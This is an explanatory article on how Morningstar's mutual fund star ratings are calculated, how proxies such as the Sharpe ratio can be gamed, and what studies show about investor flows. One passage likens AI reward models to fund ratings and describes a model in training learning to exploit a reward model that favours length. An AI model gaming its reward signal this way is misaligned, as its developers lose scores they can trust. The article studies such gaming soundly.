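# Mutual fund star ratings and what they teach about published scores

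## What is a fund star rating, and who acts on it?

A fund star rating is a grade from one to five stars that Morningstar, an investment research company in Chicago, gives to a mutual fund for its past results. Morningstar introduced the rating in 1985 and recalculates it at the end of every month from the fund's returns over the last three, five and ten years, adjusted for risk. Funds younger than three years have no stars. Morningstar grades funds on a fixed curve within each category, a group of similar funds such as those that hold large, fast-growing American companies. According to Morningstar's short account of the system, the best 10% of funds in a category receive five stars, the next 22.5% four, the next 35% three, the next 22.5% two and the bottom 10% one. Morningstar (2023) publishes the formula in a 20-page methodology document.

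A mutual fund pools money from many investors and puts it into stocks, bonds or other securities. Investors buy shares from the fund and can sell them back on any business day, receiving each share's equal portion of the portfolio's current value. A separate firm, the investment adviser, chooses what the fund holds. That firm and its affiliates are usually called the "fund company". American mutual funds held $31.4 trillion at the end of 2025, according to *US Mutual Funds* (2026), a chapter in the annual fact book of the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the industry's trade association. Households owned 87% of that money, and about 72.7 million households had money in at least one fund.

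### How a fund company earns its money

The fund company takes its pay out of the pool. *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees and Expenses*, an investor bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, explains that a fund uses its own assets to pay its adviser a management fee and to cover distribution, accounting and legal work. The fund reports the yearly total as a percentage of its average assets, called the expense ratio. Investors don't get a bill for these costs, which instead make each share worth slightly less than it would otherwise be.

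Because the charge is a percentage of assets, a bigger fund brings in more money. ICI's *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026) reports that actively managed stock funds, whose managers pick the securities, had an average expense ratio of 0.64% in 2025, weighted by fund size, and average assets of $2.8 billion. That comes to roughly $18 million a year per fund, including the management fee. If investors add 10% to the fund and the rate stays the same, it collects about $1.8 million more a year, even if the manager's stock picks are no better. Costs rise more slowly because bills for audits, accounting and directors are more or less fixed in dollars.

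Good returns also make a fund bigger, so the manager has a direct but small stake in performance. A fund that beats its rivals by two percentage points in a year ends the year about 2% larger than it otherwise would have been, while new customers can double its size. A fund company therefore has reason to care at least as much about flow (the money investors add minus what they withdraw) as about returns, and to care about anything that might attract flow, including stars. From 2016 through 2025, by ICI's count, investors took a net $3.4 trillion out of actively managed US stock funds, while index funds, which copy a market index at low cost, had net inflows. Companies merge or close funds that draw too little interest. In 2025 they merged or closed 461 mutual funds and opened 134.

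### Why buyers wanted a grade

The buyer of an actively managed fund pays for the manager's skill but can't observe it directly. The SEC's *Mutual Funds*, a guide for beginners, says that an active fund's results depend heavily on its manager's skill, and that past performance does not predict future returns. Both statements can be true if luck affects returns enough to hide skill over the few years of history that a buyer can inspect.

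Luck can easily give an unskilled manager a good record or hide real skill for a decade. If 1,000 managers have no skill and each has an even chance of beating the average in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years running. If a skilled manager beats similar funds by one percentage point a year on average, but luck moves each year's result with a standard deviation of five points, that manager has more than a one in three chance of trailing those funds after three years and about a one in four chance after ten.

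In the mid-1980s buyers had few tools for this problem. Don Phillips, a longtime Morningstar executive writing for the company, recalls in *The Morningstar Rating for Funds* (2018) that the number of American funds had just passed 1,000, too many for an individual or a financial adviser to examine one by one. Performance tables ranked funds over quarters or calendar years. Most left out costs, although the commission on a purchase could reach 8.5%, and they did not adjust for risk. Joe Mansueto, who had founded Morningstar in 1984, included star ratings in a new publication, the *Mutual Fund Sourcebook*. His rating required at least three years of history, gave more weight to longer records, and deducted points for costs and risk.

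The stars summarized past performance better than the tables they replaced, but buyers earn only the returns that come after they buy. Phillips calls the stars "a grade, not a prediction", and a starting point for research.

### Four parties with different aims

Morningstar earns money when people trust and use its ratings. According to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with the SEC for 2025, the company rates its clients' funds and typically charges a licensing fee for use of the ratings. It also manages a series of mutual funds. The filing lists these arrangements among the risks to the business because they expose the company to claims that it is "both the referee and the player". Because the ratings follow a fixed curve, about a third of the funds rated in a category have four or five stars, so Morningstar cannot please its clients by giving out more high ratings. But it still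 decides how to write the formula and draw the categories.

Rated fund companies want assets, and stars help attract them. *About Morningstar*, a Los Angeles Times note published when Morningstar was privately owned, described financial planners using the stars, advertisements citing them, and investors and the media treating them as a guide.

In *What US Households Consider When They Select Mutual Funds, 2025*, Bogdan and Schrass (2026) report for ICI that 83% of fund-owning households considered a rating service's rating when they chose a fund. That figure includes 22% who called the rating "not very important", 42% who called it somewhat important and 19% who called it very important. By comparison, 48% called past performance very important, and 49% said this of fees. The survey may understate the influence of ratings, for two reasons. Stars are calculated from past performance, so a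 household that looks at past performance is already looking at much of what determines the stars. Also, about half of these households bought funds through a professional, and Bogdan and Schrass suggest that advisers may have screened the funds beforehand, so the rating no longer distinguishes the ones the client sees. Economists have also measured how investors move their money when a rating changes, which is better evidence than survey answers.

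Regulation aims to inform buyers and keep sellers from misleading them. The SEC requires every fund to publish a standard table of fees. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, regulates how they advertise fund rankings under *2212. Use of Investment Companies Rankings in Retail Communications*. A firm may use only rankings from an independent body that the fund company has not hired to rank it, or rankings based on such a body's measurements. The advertisement must name the category, the number of funds in it, the period and the criteria. It must also explain the meaning of any symbol, such as a star, and state that past performance is no guarantee of future results. The rule dates from 1994 and does not test whether a ranking predicts anything, so an advertisement can comply and still draw money to a fund that was merely lucky.

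### Two ways a proxy fails

A star rating is a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot easily measure, called the target. Morningstar states as a principle that manager skill should affect the relative ratings of two funds more than market events beyond the managers' control, so its target is skill. Investors' target is future return. A rating could measure skill well but predict returns badly, for instance if a skilled manager leaves soon after the fund earns five stars.

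The general warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the later history: Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular the year after. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (The word "target" there means the number that people chase, which is the proxy.)

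*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan covers, two of which matter most for funds. In the regressional one, the proxy is the target plus noise, so whoever picks the highest scores picks a good deal of noise along with the quality. In the adversarial one, somebody with a stake in the score acts to raise it.

A saver who sorts a list of funds by three-year return and buys the one at the top runs into the regressional kind. Keep the earlier assumption about luck, and let true skill vary among managers with a standard deviation of one percentage point a year. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a manager's skill is the lead over similar funds multiplied by the share of the variation in records that comes from skill:

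share = (variance of skill) / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

Over three years the variance of average luck is 25/3, so the share of a fund's lead that comes from skill is 1/(1 + 8.3), or about a tenth. If a fund led by five points a year, its manager probably adds about half a point a year, though the saver expected five. Nobody cheated, and the top fund is still a better bet than one picked at random. In principle, the saver can correct for luck by discounting the lead or waiting for more data, since ten years of returns raise the share to a little over a quarter. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls this seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics provides the discount.

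An example of the adversarial kind is the manager of a small-company fund who sees that large companies are doing better this year and buys some of them. The fund climbs the ranking of small-company funds, but its manager has become no better at picking small companies, and investors who wanted a small-company fund now own something else. This is gaming, which means raising a score without raising what the score is meant to measure. It can only happen where the rated party knows roughly how the score works and gains from a higher one, as fund companies do. More data may not help, because the extra years can contain more of the same behaviour. A fixed discount would not correct the scores either, since the distortion depends on what managers choose to do. If the weaker managers game more than the good ones, they can even end up ranked higher.

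Knowing the formula can also change behaviour for the better. A fund company that cuts its fees raises its score, and its investors keep the difference. Phillips regards this as perhaps the greatest benefit of the stars. He thinks they push managers toward a long horizon, lower costs and less reckless risk, much as school grades exist to make pupils work and not to help employers. He argues from incentives and offers no measurements, but his argument points to the right test of a fund company's reaction to the rating, which is whether investors end up better off or only the score goes up. Past returns alone often cannot settle this, because a five-star fund that later disappoints may have been lucky or may have manipulated its rating, and the returns look much the same either way. Researchers have therefore had to look at what the funds held, when they traded and which funds their sponsors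 chose to show.

### Leaderboards and reward models

Two kinds of score in artificial intelligence involve similar parties. A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their test scores or by user votes. Whoever runs it is the rater, the companies that build the models are like the fund companies, customers who choose a model by its rank are like the investors, and the regulator is any public authority that polices what developers say about their scores. A reward model is a model that scores another model's outputs so that developers can use the scores in training. The reward model is the rater, and the model in training is the rated party. The developer relies on the scores, as an investor does, but also comes closest to being the regulator, since it sets the rules of training and can stop it. The comparison is weakest for the rated party, because a fund manager reads a formula and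 decides how to respond, whereas training strengthens whatever outputs score well, whether or not the model understands the scoring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper reserves "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates its reward model, which the models in its experiments were too weak to do.

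## How is the star rating calculated?

For each of the three periods, Morningstar calculates one risk-adjusted number from each fund's monthly returns, ranks the funds in each category by that number and assigns stars by rank. It then averages each fund's stars into an overall rating. Anyone who has the returns can repeat these steps in a spreadsheet.

### From monthly prices to MRAR

Morningstar first calculates the fund's total return for each month. It divides the net asset value (the value of one share) at the end of the month by the value a month earlier, and adds back dividends and other payouts as if the investor had reinvested them. This return is already net of the fund's running expenses. Morningstar does not adjust it for sales commissions, and adjusts it for taxes only for funds that hold tax-exempt municipal bonds.

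Next comes a comparison with an investment that carries practically no risk. For funds in dollars this is the three-month US Treasury bill. If TR is the fund's total return for the month and RF the return on the bill, the excess return is

ER = (1 + TR) / (1 + RF) − 1

A cautious investor prefers a steady 1% a month to a return that swings wildly around 1%. Morningstar Risk-Adjusted Return (MRAR) puts a number on that preference. It is the riskless yearly return, over and above Treasury bills, that such an investor would value exactly as much as the fund's actual run of returns. Economists call this a certainty equivalent. The formula is

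MRAR(γ) = [ (1/T) × Σ (1 + ER)^(−γ) ]^(−12/γ) − 1

where T is the number of months (36, 60 or 120) and the sum runs over all of them. The Greek letter gamma, γ, sets how cautious the investor is. At −1 only the average return matters, at 0 only compound growth matters, and above 0 risk costs something extra. Morningstar uses 2, which its analysts concluded fits the typical retail investor.

*Rating Criteria, Risk Measures, and Risk Consistency* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when γ is 2, ranking funds by this formula gives the same order as ranking them by the average of 1 − W^(−2), where W is what one dollar becomes in a month. A 20% gain scores 0.31 and a 20% loss scores −0.56, so the loss lowers the average nearly twice as much as the gain raises it.

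Morningstar's own example is a fund whose return each month is equally likely to be −4%, 2% or 8%. Treating those as excess returns, the average inside the brackets is

(0.96^(−2) + 1.02^(−2) + 1.08^(−2)) / 3 = (1.08507 + 0.96117 + 0.85734) / 3 = 0.96786

and 0.96786^(−1/2) − 1 is about 1.65%. The fund earns 2% a month on average, but the model investor would trade it for a certain 1.65%. Over twelve months that compounds to an MRAR of 21.7%.

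*Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) shows that when returns follow a bell curve, the deduction for risk equals half the variance times the investor's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution that equals γ + 1. MRAR uses γ = 2, so the deduction is 1.5 times the variance. The three returns above have a variance of 0.0024, so this approximation gives a deduction of 0.36 percentage points, compared with 0.35 from the full formula.

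Morningstar doesn't use the Sharpe ratio, the best-known measure of this kind, because it can favor the riskier fund in bad markets, while MRAR always counts risk against a fund. The Sharpe ratio divides a fund's average excess return by the standard deviation of those returns. If two funds both trail Treasury bills by 6% a year, and one has a standard deviation of 10% and the other 20%, their ratios are −0.6 and −0.3, so the more volatile fund ranks higher.

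Within a category, though, the deduction for risk may not change fund rankings much, because the funds hold similar securities and lose similar amounts to it. A Morningstar (2023) data guide includes a sample fund whose return over Treasury bills falls from 10.14% to 8.72% after the deduction, while its rank moves only from the 52nd percentile to the 53rd. Another sample lists five three-star funds, and the one with the largest deduction, about three points, still has the highest MRAR. These are only illustrations, but they suggest that a manager who wants a higher rank should mostly look for higher returns.

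### From MRAR to stars

A fund enters the ranking once it has 36 continuous months of returns, if its category contains at least five funds. Morningstar sorts the category by MRAR and applies cutoffs at 10, 32.5, 67.5 and 90 percent from the top. In a category of 200 funds, 20 get five stars, 45 get four, 70 get three, 45 get two and 20 get one. The funds in 20th and 21st place differ by a whole star even if their MRARs differ by a hundredth of a point. Because only rank counts, the top 20 get five stars even in a year when all 200 lose money.

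Many funds sell the same portfolio in several share classes with different fees. Morningstar rates each class, but all the classes of a fund together count as one fund in the ranking. Otherwise, a company could take up more of the top places in a category by splitting one good fund into many classes.

A fund with a long record gets three separate ratings, and all three compare it with its current category, even if it spent most of those years in another one. Morningstar then takes a weighted average of the stars:

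| Length of record | 10-year stars | 5-year stars | 3-year stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years to under 5 | none | none | 100% |
| 5 years to under 10 | none | 60% | 40% |
| 10 years or more | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Suppose a fund has three stars for the past ten years, two for the past five and two for the past three. Its weighted average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.5. Morningstar always rounds halves up, so the fund gets three stars overall. Similarly, a fund with four stars for ten years and five for the shorter periods averages 4.5 and gets five stars, and a fund with two stars for ten years and one for the shorter periods averages 1.5 and gets two.

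The table seems to favour the ten-year record, but the latest three years sit inside all three windows. As a rough guide, spread each period's weight evenly over its months. The latest three years then carry the whole 20% of the three-year rating, three fifths of the 30% and three tenths of the 50%, which adds up to 53%. The two years before them carry 22%, and the five oldest years together carry 25%. One recent month therefore weighs about three and a half times as much as a month from seven years ago. For a fund with a record of between five and ten years, the latest three years carry 76%. (Stars depend on ranks, so the true influence of any month varies from fund to fund.)

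Ratings can also jump for reasons unrelated to what the manager is doing now. Fund companies can anticipate two such changes. One occurs when a fund gets its first five-year rating. In the guide's example, a fund is 59 months old and has five stars for its latest three years. A month later it gets a five-year rating, and if its early years were bad enough to make that one star, its overall rating drops to three. The other change occurs when old months drop out of the three-year record. Markets fell steeply in March 2020, and that month left every fund's three-year record at the end of March 2023, which helped the funds it had hurt most.

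### How the formula has changed

The rating's name and percentages have stayed the same for decades, but the calculation of the underlying score has changed. *Morningstar's Risk-adjusted Ratings* (Sharpe, 1998) describes the earlier version. Morningstar took a fund's return above Treasury bills, divided it by a figure for the fund's group, usually the group's average, and subtracted a risk score. The risk score was the fund's average monthly shortfall against Treasury bills, counting months without a shortfall as zero, divided by the group's average. Morningstar used only four groups: domestic stock, international stock, taxable bond and municipal bond funds.

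Sharpe objected that return and risk in Morningstar's old formula both grew in proportion to the amount invested. If a fund's return outweighed its risk score, borrowing to double the position also doubled the final score. An investor trying to maximize the score would therefore either borrow to the limit or hold only Treasury bills. Under Morningstar Risk-Adjusted Return (MRAR), the deduction for risk grows with the square of the position, so beyond some point more borrowing lowers the score.

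Morningstar's two 2023 documents list these revisions:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1985 | First US ratings, with broad asset classes as peer groups |
| March 31, 2001 | First European ratings, for three years only, within categories |
| June 30, 2002 | US ratings move to categories and to MRAR; share classes of one fund share a single weight; new adjustment for funds that change category |
| March 1, 2006 | Exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange) get US stars by comparison with mutual funds' cutoffs |
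| July 31, 2006 | US cutoffs no longer rounded to whole numbers of funds; each star level takes funds up to its cutoff but not past it |
| September 30, 2006 | New policy of suspending ratings after a major change of strategy; US calculation unchanged |
| October 31, 2006 | European ratings add five-year, ten-year and overall stars, and begin to deduct exit charges |
| October 31, 2016 | Sales charges drop out of the US and European calculation; US exchange-traded funds and mutual funds share one ranking; the adjustment for category changes ends |
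| February 28, 2023 | New riskless rates for a dozen or so markets outside the United States, some in use since October 2021 |

The 2002 revision is by far the largest, and researchers have used it as a natural experiment.

### A measure that resists manipulation

Morningstar adopted MRAR to describe investors' preferences. MRAR also turned out to be harder to manipulate than the Sharpe ratio, which a manager without skill can inflate.

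A manager can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio without forecasting anything by selling options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a security at a fixed price, so the seller collects a fee today and gives up any gain above that price. This can improve the ratio because the Sharpe ratio counts an unusually good year as variability, just like a bad one. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) calculated how far this can go in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*. They took a stock index that beats the riskless rate by ten percentage points a year with a volatility of 15%, which has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631 on yearly returns. Selling 0.84 calls for each share raises the ratio to 0.731. A mixture that also includes selling puts, which amounts to insuring other people against a fall in the index, raises it to 0.743 but makes the fund do worse in a crash.

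The gain nearly disappears when the ratio uses monthly returns, because the best possible strategy then raises it only from 0.192 to 0.194. This trick is therefore a minor worry for mutual funds, which have monthly records. Selling insurance against rare disasters is more dangerous, because a short record may contain no disaster. Goetzmann and colleagues recount press reports about Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. It had apparently earned part of its record by selling puts on American stock indexes. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly $43 million.

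Another method is to change the level of risk partway through the period. A manager who has had a lucky start can take less risk for the rest of it. Goetzmann and colleagues show that moving entirely into Treasury bills would go too far, because it lowers the average return and usually raises the variance. After a bad start, the manager does better to borrow heavily, so that later returns outweigh the early ones. By the formula in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, a manager who has lost money for the first 40% of the period, and whose best strategy has a ratio of 0.6, can still expect to finish with a ratio of about 0.43, however bad the start was.

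In 2007 the same four economists, Ingersoll, Spiegel, Goetzmann and Welch, published a "manipulation-proof" measure. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, lists the four conditions they wanted it to meet. It should give every fund a single score. The score should depend on percentage returns, not on the fund's size in dollars. Departing from the benchmark, the standard portfolio for comparison, should raise the expected score of a manager who has special information but not of one who has none. The measure should also be consistent with how prices form in a market in equilibrium.

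They showed that these conditions dictate the shape of the formula. The score must rise with every return, so that real gains count. It must be concave, meaning that each further gain adds less than the one before, or else borrowing and needless risk would pay. It must add up month by month, so that what the manager should do next does not depend on luck so far, which disposes of the timing tricks. And to fit market equilibrium it must use a power of the return. The result is

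Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ) Δt) × ln[ (1/T) × Σ ((1 + r) / (1 + rf))^(1 − ρ) ]

where r is the fund's return, rf the riskless return, Δt the length of a period in years and ρ the relative risk aversion. The fraction inside the sum is just 1 + ER. Set ρ to 3 and Δt to one twelfth, and the formula becomes

Θ = −6 × ln[ (1/T) × Σ (1 + ER)^(−2) ]

MRAR(2) is the same bracket raised to the power −6, minus one, so it equals e^Θ − 1 exactly. For the fund with returns of −4%, 2% and 8%, Θ is 0.196, and e^0.196 − 1 is again 21.7%. As Maillard notes, the only difference is that Θ is the yearly return with continuous compounding and MRAR is the ordinary yearly return. Both put any list of funds in the same order. Morningstar had been using the formula for five years when the 2007 paper appeared.

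The claim that the formula is "manipulation-proof" needs some qualification, because the proof assumes a risk aversion that suits the benchmark. Rácz gives the rule for finding it, which is roughly the benchmark's average excess return divided by its variance. For a stock index with 15% volatility and an excess return of 6.75%, the rule gives exactly 3. For a bond index with 5% volatility and an excess return of 1.5%, it gives 6, but Morningstar still uses 3. By the approximation above, a fund that simply holds this bond index scores 1.5 − 0.375, or about 1.1%, and one that borrows to hold twice as much scores 3.0 − 1.5, or 1.5%. The second manager gains almost 0.4 points a year without any skill. The formula is working as intended, because an investor with a risk aversion of 3 and no other holdings would prefer the second fund, but someone who bought a bond fund for safety might not.

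The deduction for lopsided returns is also small. Maillard calculates that for a stock fund with normal volatility, one unit of negative skewness (a tendency toward rare, large losses) raises the deduction for risk by about 3%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points a year.

### What the formula does not protect

With those reservations, option selling and well-timed borrowing are poor ways to raise a fund's expected MRAR. But buyers see a fund's star rating, not its expected MRAR, and several steps separate the two.

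The cutoffs undo part of the protection. A fund could hold Treasury bills and sell disaster insurance, gaining an extra 0.2% in 99 months out of 100 and losing 19.8% in the other one. The bet gains nothing on average, and the formula correctly penalizes it in the long run, bringing the fund's MRAR to about −1% a year. But the fund has a 70% chance of going 36 months without the loss, which would give it an MRAR of 2.4%. In a category whose funds differ by only a percentage point or two, that could be enough for five stars. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers without skill can game any pay scheme that rewards superior performance, even one with penalties and delayed bonuses, although some performance measures can't themselves be gamed. If investors put more money into funds with more stars, fund companies are paid under a scheme of this kind.

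A fund can also raise its score by smoothing, which means spreading losses over several months when reporting the value of assets that rarely trade. Rácz writes that smoothing cannot improve a manipulation-proof score, but if the returns of −4%, 2% and 8% are reported as three months of 1.88%, MRAR rises from 21.7% to 25.1% while the investor ends up with the same money. Morningstar's guide compares two funds that both gained 9.38% in a year, and the steadier one gets an MRAR of 9.37% against 9.10%. Steadier returns raise MRAR whether they come from the portfolio or from estimated prices. This hardly matters for a fund that holds large listed companies, since the market sets the prices, but even there a three-year rating uses just 37 month-end values.

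The formula also takes the category as given, so a fund that would be average among its true peers may look excellent in another category. It doesn't control which funds are ranked either, and a fund that closes drops out. Closures make it harder for the remaining funds to earn a high rating. Tenth place among 100 funds earns five stars, but if ten weak funds close, tenth place among 90 earns four. A company that closes a one-star fund still benefits because it no longer has to explain that fund's rating.

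## Do investors follow the stars or the performance behind them?

Investors move money toward funds with more stars. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2015), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, studied almost every actively managed American fund from December 1996 to August 2009. Compared with the rest of its category, the typical five-star fund gained new money worth about 23% of its assets over the following two years, and the typical one-star fund lost about 18%.

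That gap doesn't show that anyone looked at the stars. Morningstar calculates them from past returns, so investors who ignored the stars and bought recent winners would produce a similar pattern. Five-star funds also charged less (1.03% a year on average, against 1.74% for one-star funds) and tended to belong to larger fund companies. This makes it hard to distinguish rating-chasing (moving money to a fund because of its stars) from a response to returns, fees or marketing.

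Stars predict fund flows better than past returns do. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, calculated that five-star US stock funds took in a net $656 billion from 1997 to 2011. An equal number of funds chosen each month for the highest past returns, with or without an adjustment for risk, took in between $274 billion and $326 billion. But this is a correlation. Stars reflect fees, risk and up to ten years of history, and investors may care about those things directly. A better test would compare funds that have different star ratings but are otherwise nearly the same.

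### What happens when a rating changes

Del Guercio and Tkac (2001) ran an event study, which compares what happens after an event with a forecast of what would have happened without it. They followed 3,388 US stock funds from November 1996 to October 1999, forecast each fund's normal flow, and called the difference between actual and forecast flow "abnormal".

One kind of event was a fund's first rating. Investors could already see nearly all of the returns behind it. Even so, a first rating of five stars brought an average of $26 million in abnormal flow over six months, 53% above the forecast. (The percentage refers to the expected flow, not to the fund's assets.)

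The sample also included more than 12,000 rating changes. According to *Oh, Those Stars in Your Eyes*, a report on the study in the trade magazine Financial Planning, an upgrade from four stars to five brought in $44 million, or 35%, more than normal. Upgrades to four stars and downgrades to three had smaller but statistically significant effects, although a first rating of three or four stars made little difference. Part of the response was immediate, which suggested to Del Guercio and Tkac that some investors watch the ratings closely and treat a change as news about the fund.

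An event study is only as good as its forecast of fund flows. A fund often reaches five stars because it has just had some good months. If the forecast understates how strongly investors react to those months, the study will attribute to the star money that the returns attracted. Del Guercio and Tkac's 2008 version checks for this by looking at funds that rose in Morningstar's percentile ranking without gaining a star. According to Huang, Li and Weng's *Star Ratings and the Incentives of Mutual Funds* (2020), those funds had no significant abnormal flow, while upgrades from four stars to five brought abnormal flow of 53% to 61%.

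### Comparing funds on either side of a cutoff

Reuter and Zitzewitz relied less on forecasting. Funds just below and just above a cutoff have almost the same record, and one lucky month may have decided which of them gets the extra star. If flows rise gradually with rank and then jump at the cutoff, the star is the likely cause of the jump. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, the equation is

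next month's flow = δ × (1 if above the cutoff, 0 if below) + λ × percentile rank + controls

Here λ captures the gradual effect of better performance and δ measures the jump. Reuter and Zitzewitz used only share classes within five percentiles of a cutoff, and compared each one with others in the same category and month. Their basic controls included size, fees, sales charges and trading activity. A stricter version added past returns and past flows. The jumps, as a percentage of the share class's assets, were

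| Cutoff | Basic controls | Stricter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Four to five stars | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Three to four stars | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Two to three stars | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| One to two stars | 0.34 | 0.31 |

All eight are statistically significant. If funds just above a cutoff had some hidden attraction, such as a better sales force, they should already have been drawing more money in the month before investors saw the new rating. Reuter and Zitzewitz found no consistent jump in that month. They also found no sign that funds had manipulated their returns to land just above a cutoff.

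For whole funds, combining all share classes, an extra star at either of the top two cutoffs brought in new money equal to 0.6% of assets in the next month, 1.8% within six months, 2.3% within a year and 2.9% within two years. For an active stock fund of average size and cost today, 2.3% would be about $65 million, which would generate roughly $420,000 a year in fees. An extra star at the lowest cutoff had no reliable effect on whole funds' flows. Extra stars had a stronger effect on small funds, funds under five years old and funds with sales charges, which brokers usually sell.

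Reuter and Zitzewitz attribute about 9 points of the 41-point gap between five-star and one-star funds to the stars themselves. The other 32 come from returns, fees, marketing and whatever else accompanies a high rating, so on these figures investors mostly follow those things rather than the stars.

The 9 points are probably an underestimate, though. Funds close to a cutoff keep crossing it. After controlling for rank, Reuter and Zitzewitz found that a fund just above the cutoff one month was hardly more likely than a fund just below it to be above it in later months. Their design therefore measures roughly the effect of having an extra star for one month. Most funds keep their stars for longer, since Ben-David and colleagues found that only about 11% change rating in a typical month.

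### Morningstar's reply

Don Phillips, then Morningstar's managing director, disagreed with the 2001 event study. He told Financial Planning that the link between stars and flows was "more of a correlation than a causation". In this view, investors want good long-term returns, moderate risk and low costs, and the formula gives more stars to funds with these qualities, so money would go to much the same funds without any stars. He added that nobody could tell whether investors chose these funds by following the stars blindly or by weighing several factors.

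The cutoff design separated the effect of the stars from that of the performance behind them, at least for funds near the cutoff. The results contradict the claim that stars have no effect of their own, but Phillips could still be largely right, because most of the gap in flows may reflect what investors would have wanted without the stars.

Morningstar has since seemed less modest about its influence. In 2026 it published a study of American funds whose ratings changed between 2011 and 2025. The study mainly concerns the Medalist Rating, a separate, forward-looking assessment of a fund's people, investment process and parent company, with grades of Gold, Silver, Bronze, Neutral and Negative. Active funds that rose to one of the three medals grew by 39% over two years through new money, while those that lost their medal shrank by 14%.

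The study compares the Medalist Rating with star ratings. Funds upgraded in either system grew by around 40%. Funds shrank by 12% in the two years after a Medalist downgrade, but by only 2% after losing a star. Morningstar suggests that investors may see a lost star as a temporary setback and a lower Medalist grade as a judgment on the fund's prospects.

These figures cannot show whether investors follow the stars or the performance behind them. Morningstar compared funds with their category peers, but this does not remove the effect of the performance that may have led to the new rating. A change of manager could also affect both the Medalist grade and the flows. Morningstar also has a commercial interest. On the same web page, it offers fund companies licences to use the ratings in their marketing and describes rating changes as "catalysts that actively direct investor capital".

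### Do investors adjust for risk?

Investors who respond to performance may not understand where it came from. Suppose the market beats Treasury bills by 10%. A fund whose holdings tend to move 1.2 times as much as the market (a "beta" of 1.2) should beat Treasury bills by 12%, even if its manager has no skill. Under the Capital Asset Pricing Model (CAPM), a standard theory of risk and return, only the difference from that 12% is the manager's alpha. Other models also subtract the return that comes from holding small companies or "value" stocks, which look cheap relative to figures in the companies' accounts.

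Barber, Huang and Odean (2016), in *Which Factors Matter to Investors?*, measured how strongly flows responded to each part of a fund's return. Investors reacted much less to returns from market risk than to alpha, and the response was 72% smaller when Ben-David and colleagues repeated the calculation. Investors treated gains from company size or value stocks much more like skill.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen independently reached a similar result in 2016. They counted how often funds with positive alpha had inflows and funds with negative alpha had outflows. CAPM alphas matched the direction of flows better than those of rival models, so they concluded that CAPM was the closest to the model investors use. Barber and colleagues were more cautious, because a careful investor would discount the other sources of return as well. They called the way ordinary investors adjust for beta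 "a mystery". Star ratings did not explain it. When they were included in the calculation, flows responded less to every part of a fund's return, but the relative sizes of the responses stayed much the same.

Ben-David and colleagues argue that there was nothing to explain, because Barber and colleagues' test can suggest that investors adjust for risk when they do not. They simulated flows from investors who chase total returns and stars but ignore risk, and ran the test on these flows a thousand times. The average response was 0.81 for alpha and 0.29 for market-related returns. The real figures were 0.84 and 0.24, a difference small enough to be chance.

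The reason is that the test pools all months together, although investors react less to performance when the market makes large moves. Suppose two funds have betas of 0.8 and 1.2, and investors respond equally to a point of return from any source. In a calm month the market gains 1%, the funds' returns differ by 0.4 points, and investors add 1% of assets for each extra point. In a turbulent month the market gains 10%, the returns differ by 4 points, and investors add only 0.2% per point. A pooled regression weights each month by the square of the difference, so the turbulent month counts a hundred times as much, and the estimated response to market-related returns is (1 + 100 × 0.2) / 101, or about 0.21. If differences in alpha are equally large in both months, the estimated response to alpha is the plain average, 0.6. The regression therefore makes investors appear to discount market-related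 returns by almost two thirds.

Ben-David and colleagues also applied Berk and van Binsbergen's test to star ratings. A rule that money enters five-star funds and leaves all others predicted the direction of flows correctly 67.9% of the time, against 60.6% for CAPM alpha. Some of that lead depends on the cutoff. If the rule predicts inflows for every fund with three or more stars, its accuracy falls to 61.0%, which is not statistically better than CAPM alpha. Stars keep a smaller lead in a fairer comparison that takes equal numbers of top and bottom funds by each measure. The share of funds with inflows was 51 percentage points higher at the top than at the bottom when funds were ranked by stars, and about 45 points higher when they were ranked by either CAPM alpha or plain returns, so CAPM alpha had no advantage over plain returns.

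### The test of June 2002

Two explanations fit the results of these comparisons. Investors might want returns adjusted for a fund's style and use the stars as a convenient measure of them, or they might follow the stars however Morningstar calculates them. The two explanations predict different investor behavior when Morningstar changes the formula but the funds stay the same.

Before Morningstar began rating US funds against others in their category in June 2002, a mediocre manager could earn five stars because the fund's style was doing well. The change altered the ratings of 54% of US stock funds in one month. In the spring of 2002, investors who already adjusted for style should have favored the funds that were about to gain stars under the new formula. Ben-David and colleagues found that money followed the old stars. Beyond what past returns and style could explain, the stars explained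 a similar share of the variation in flows before the change (4.2%) and after it (4.5%).

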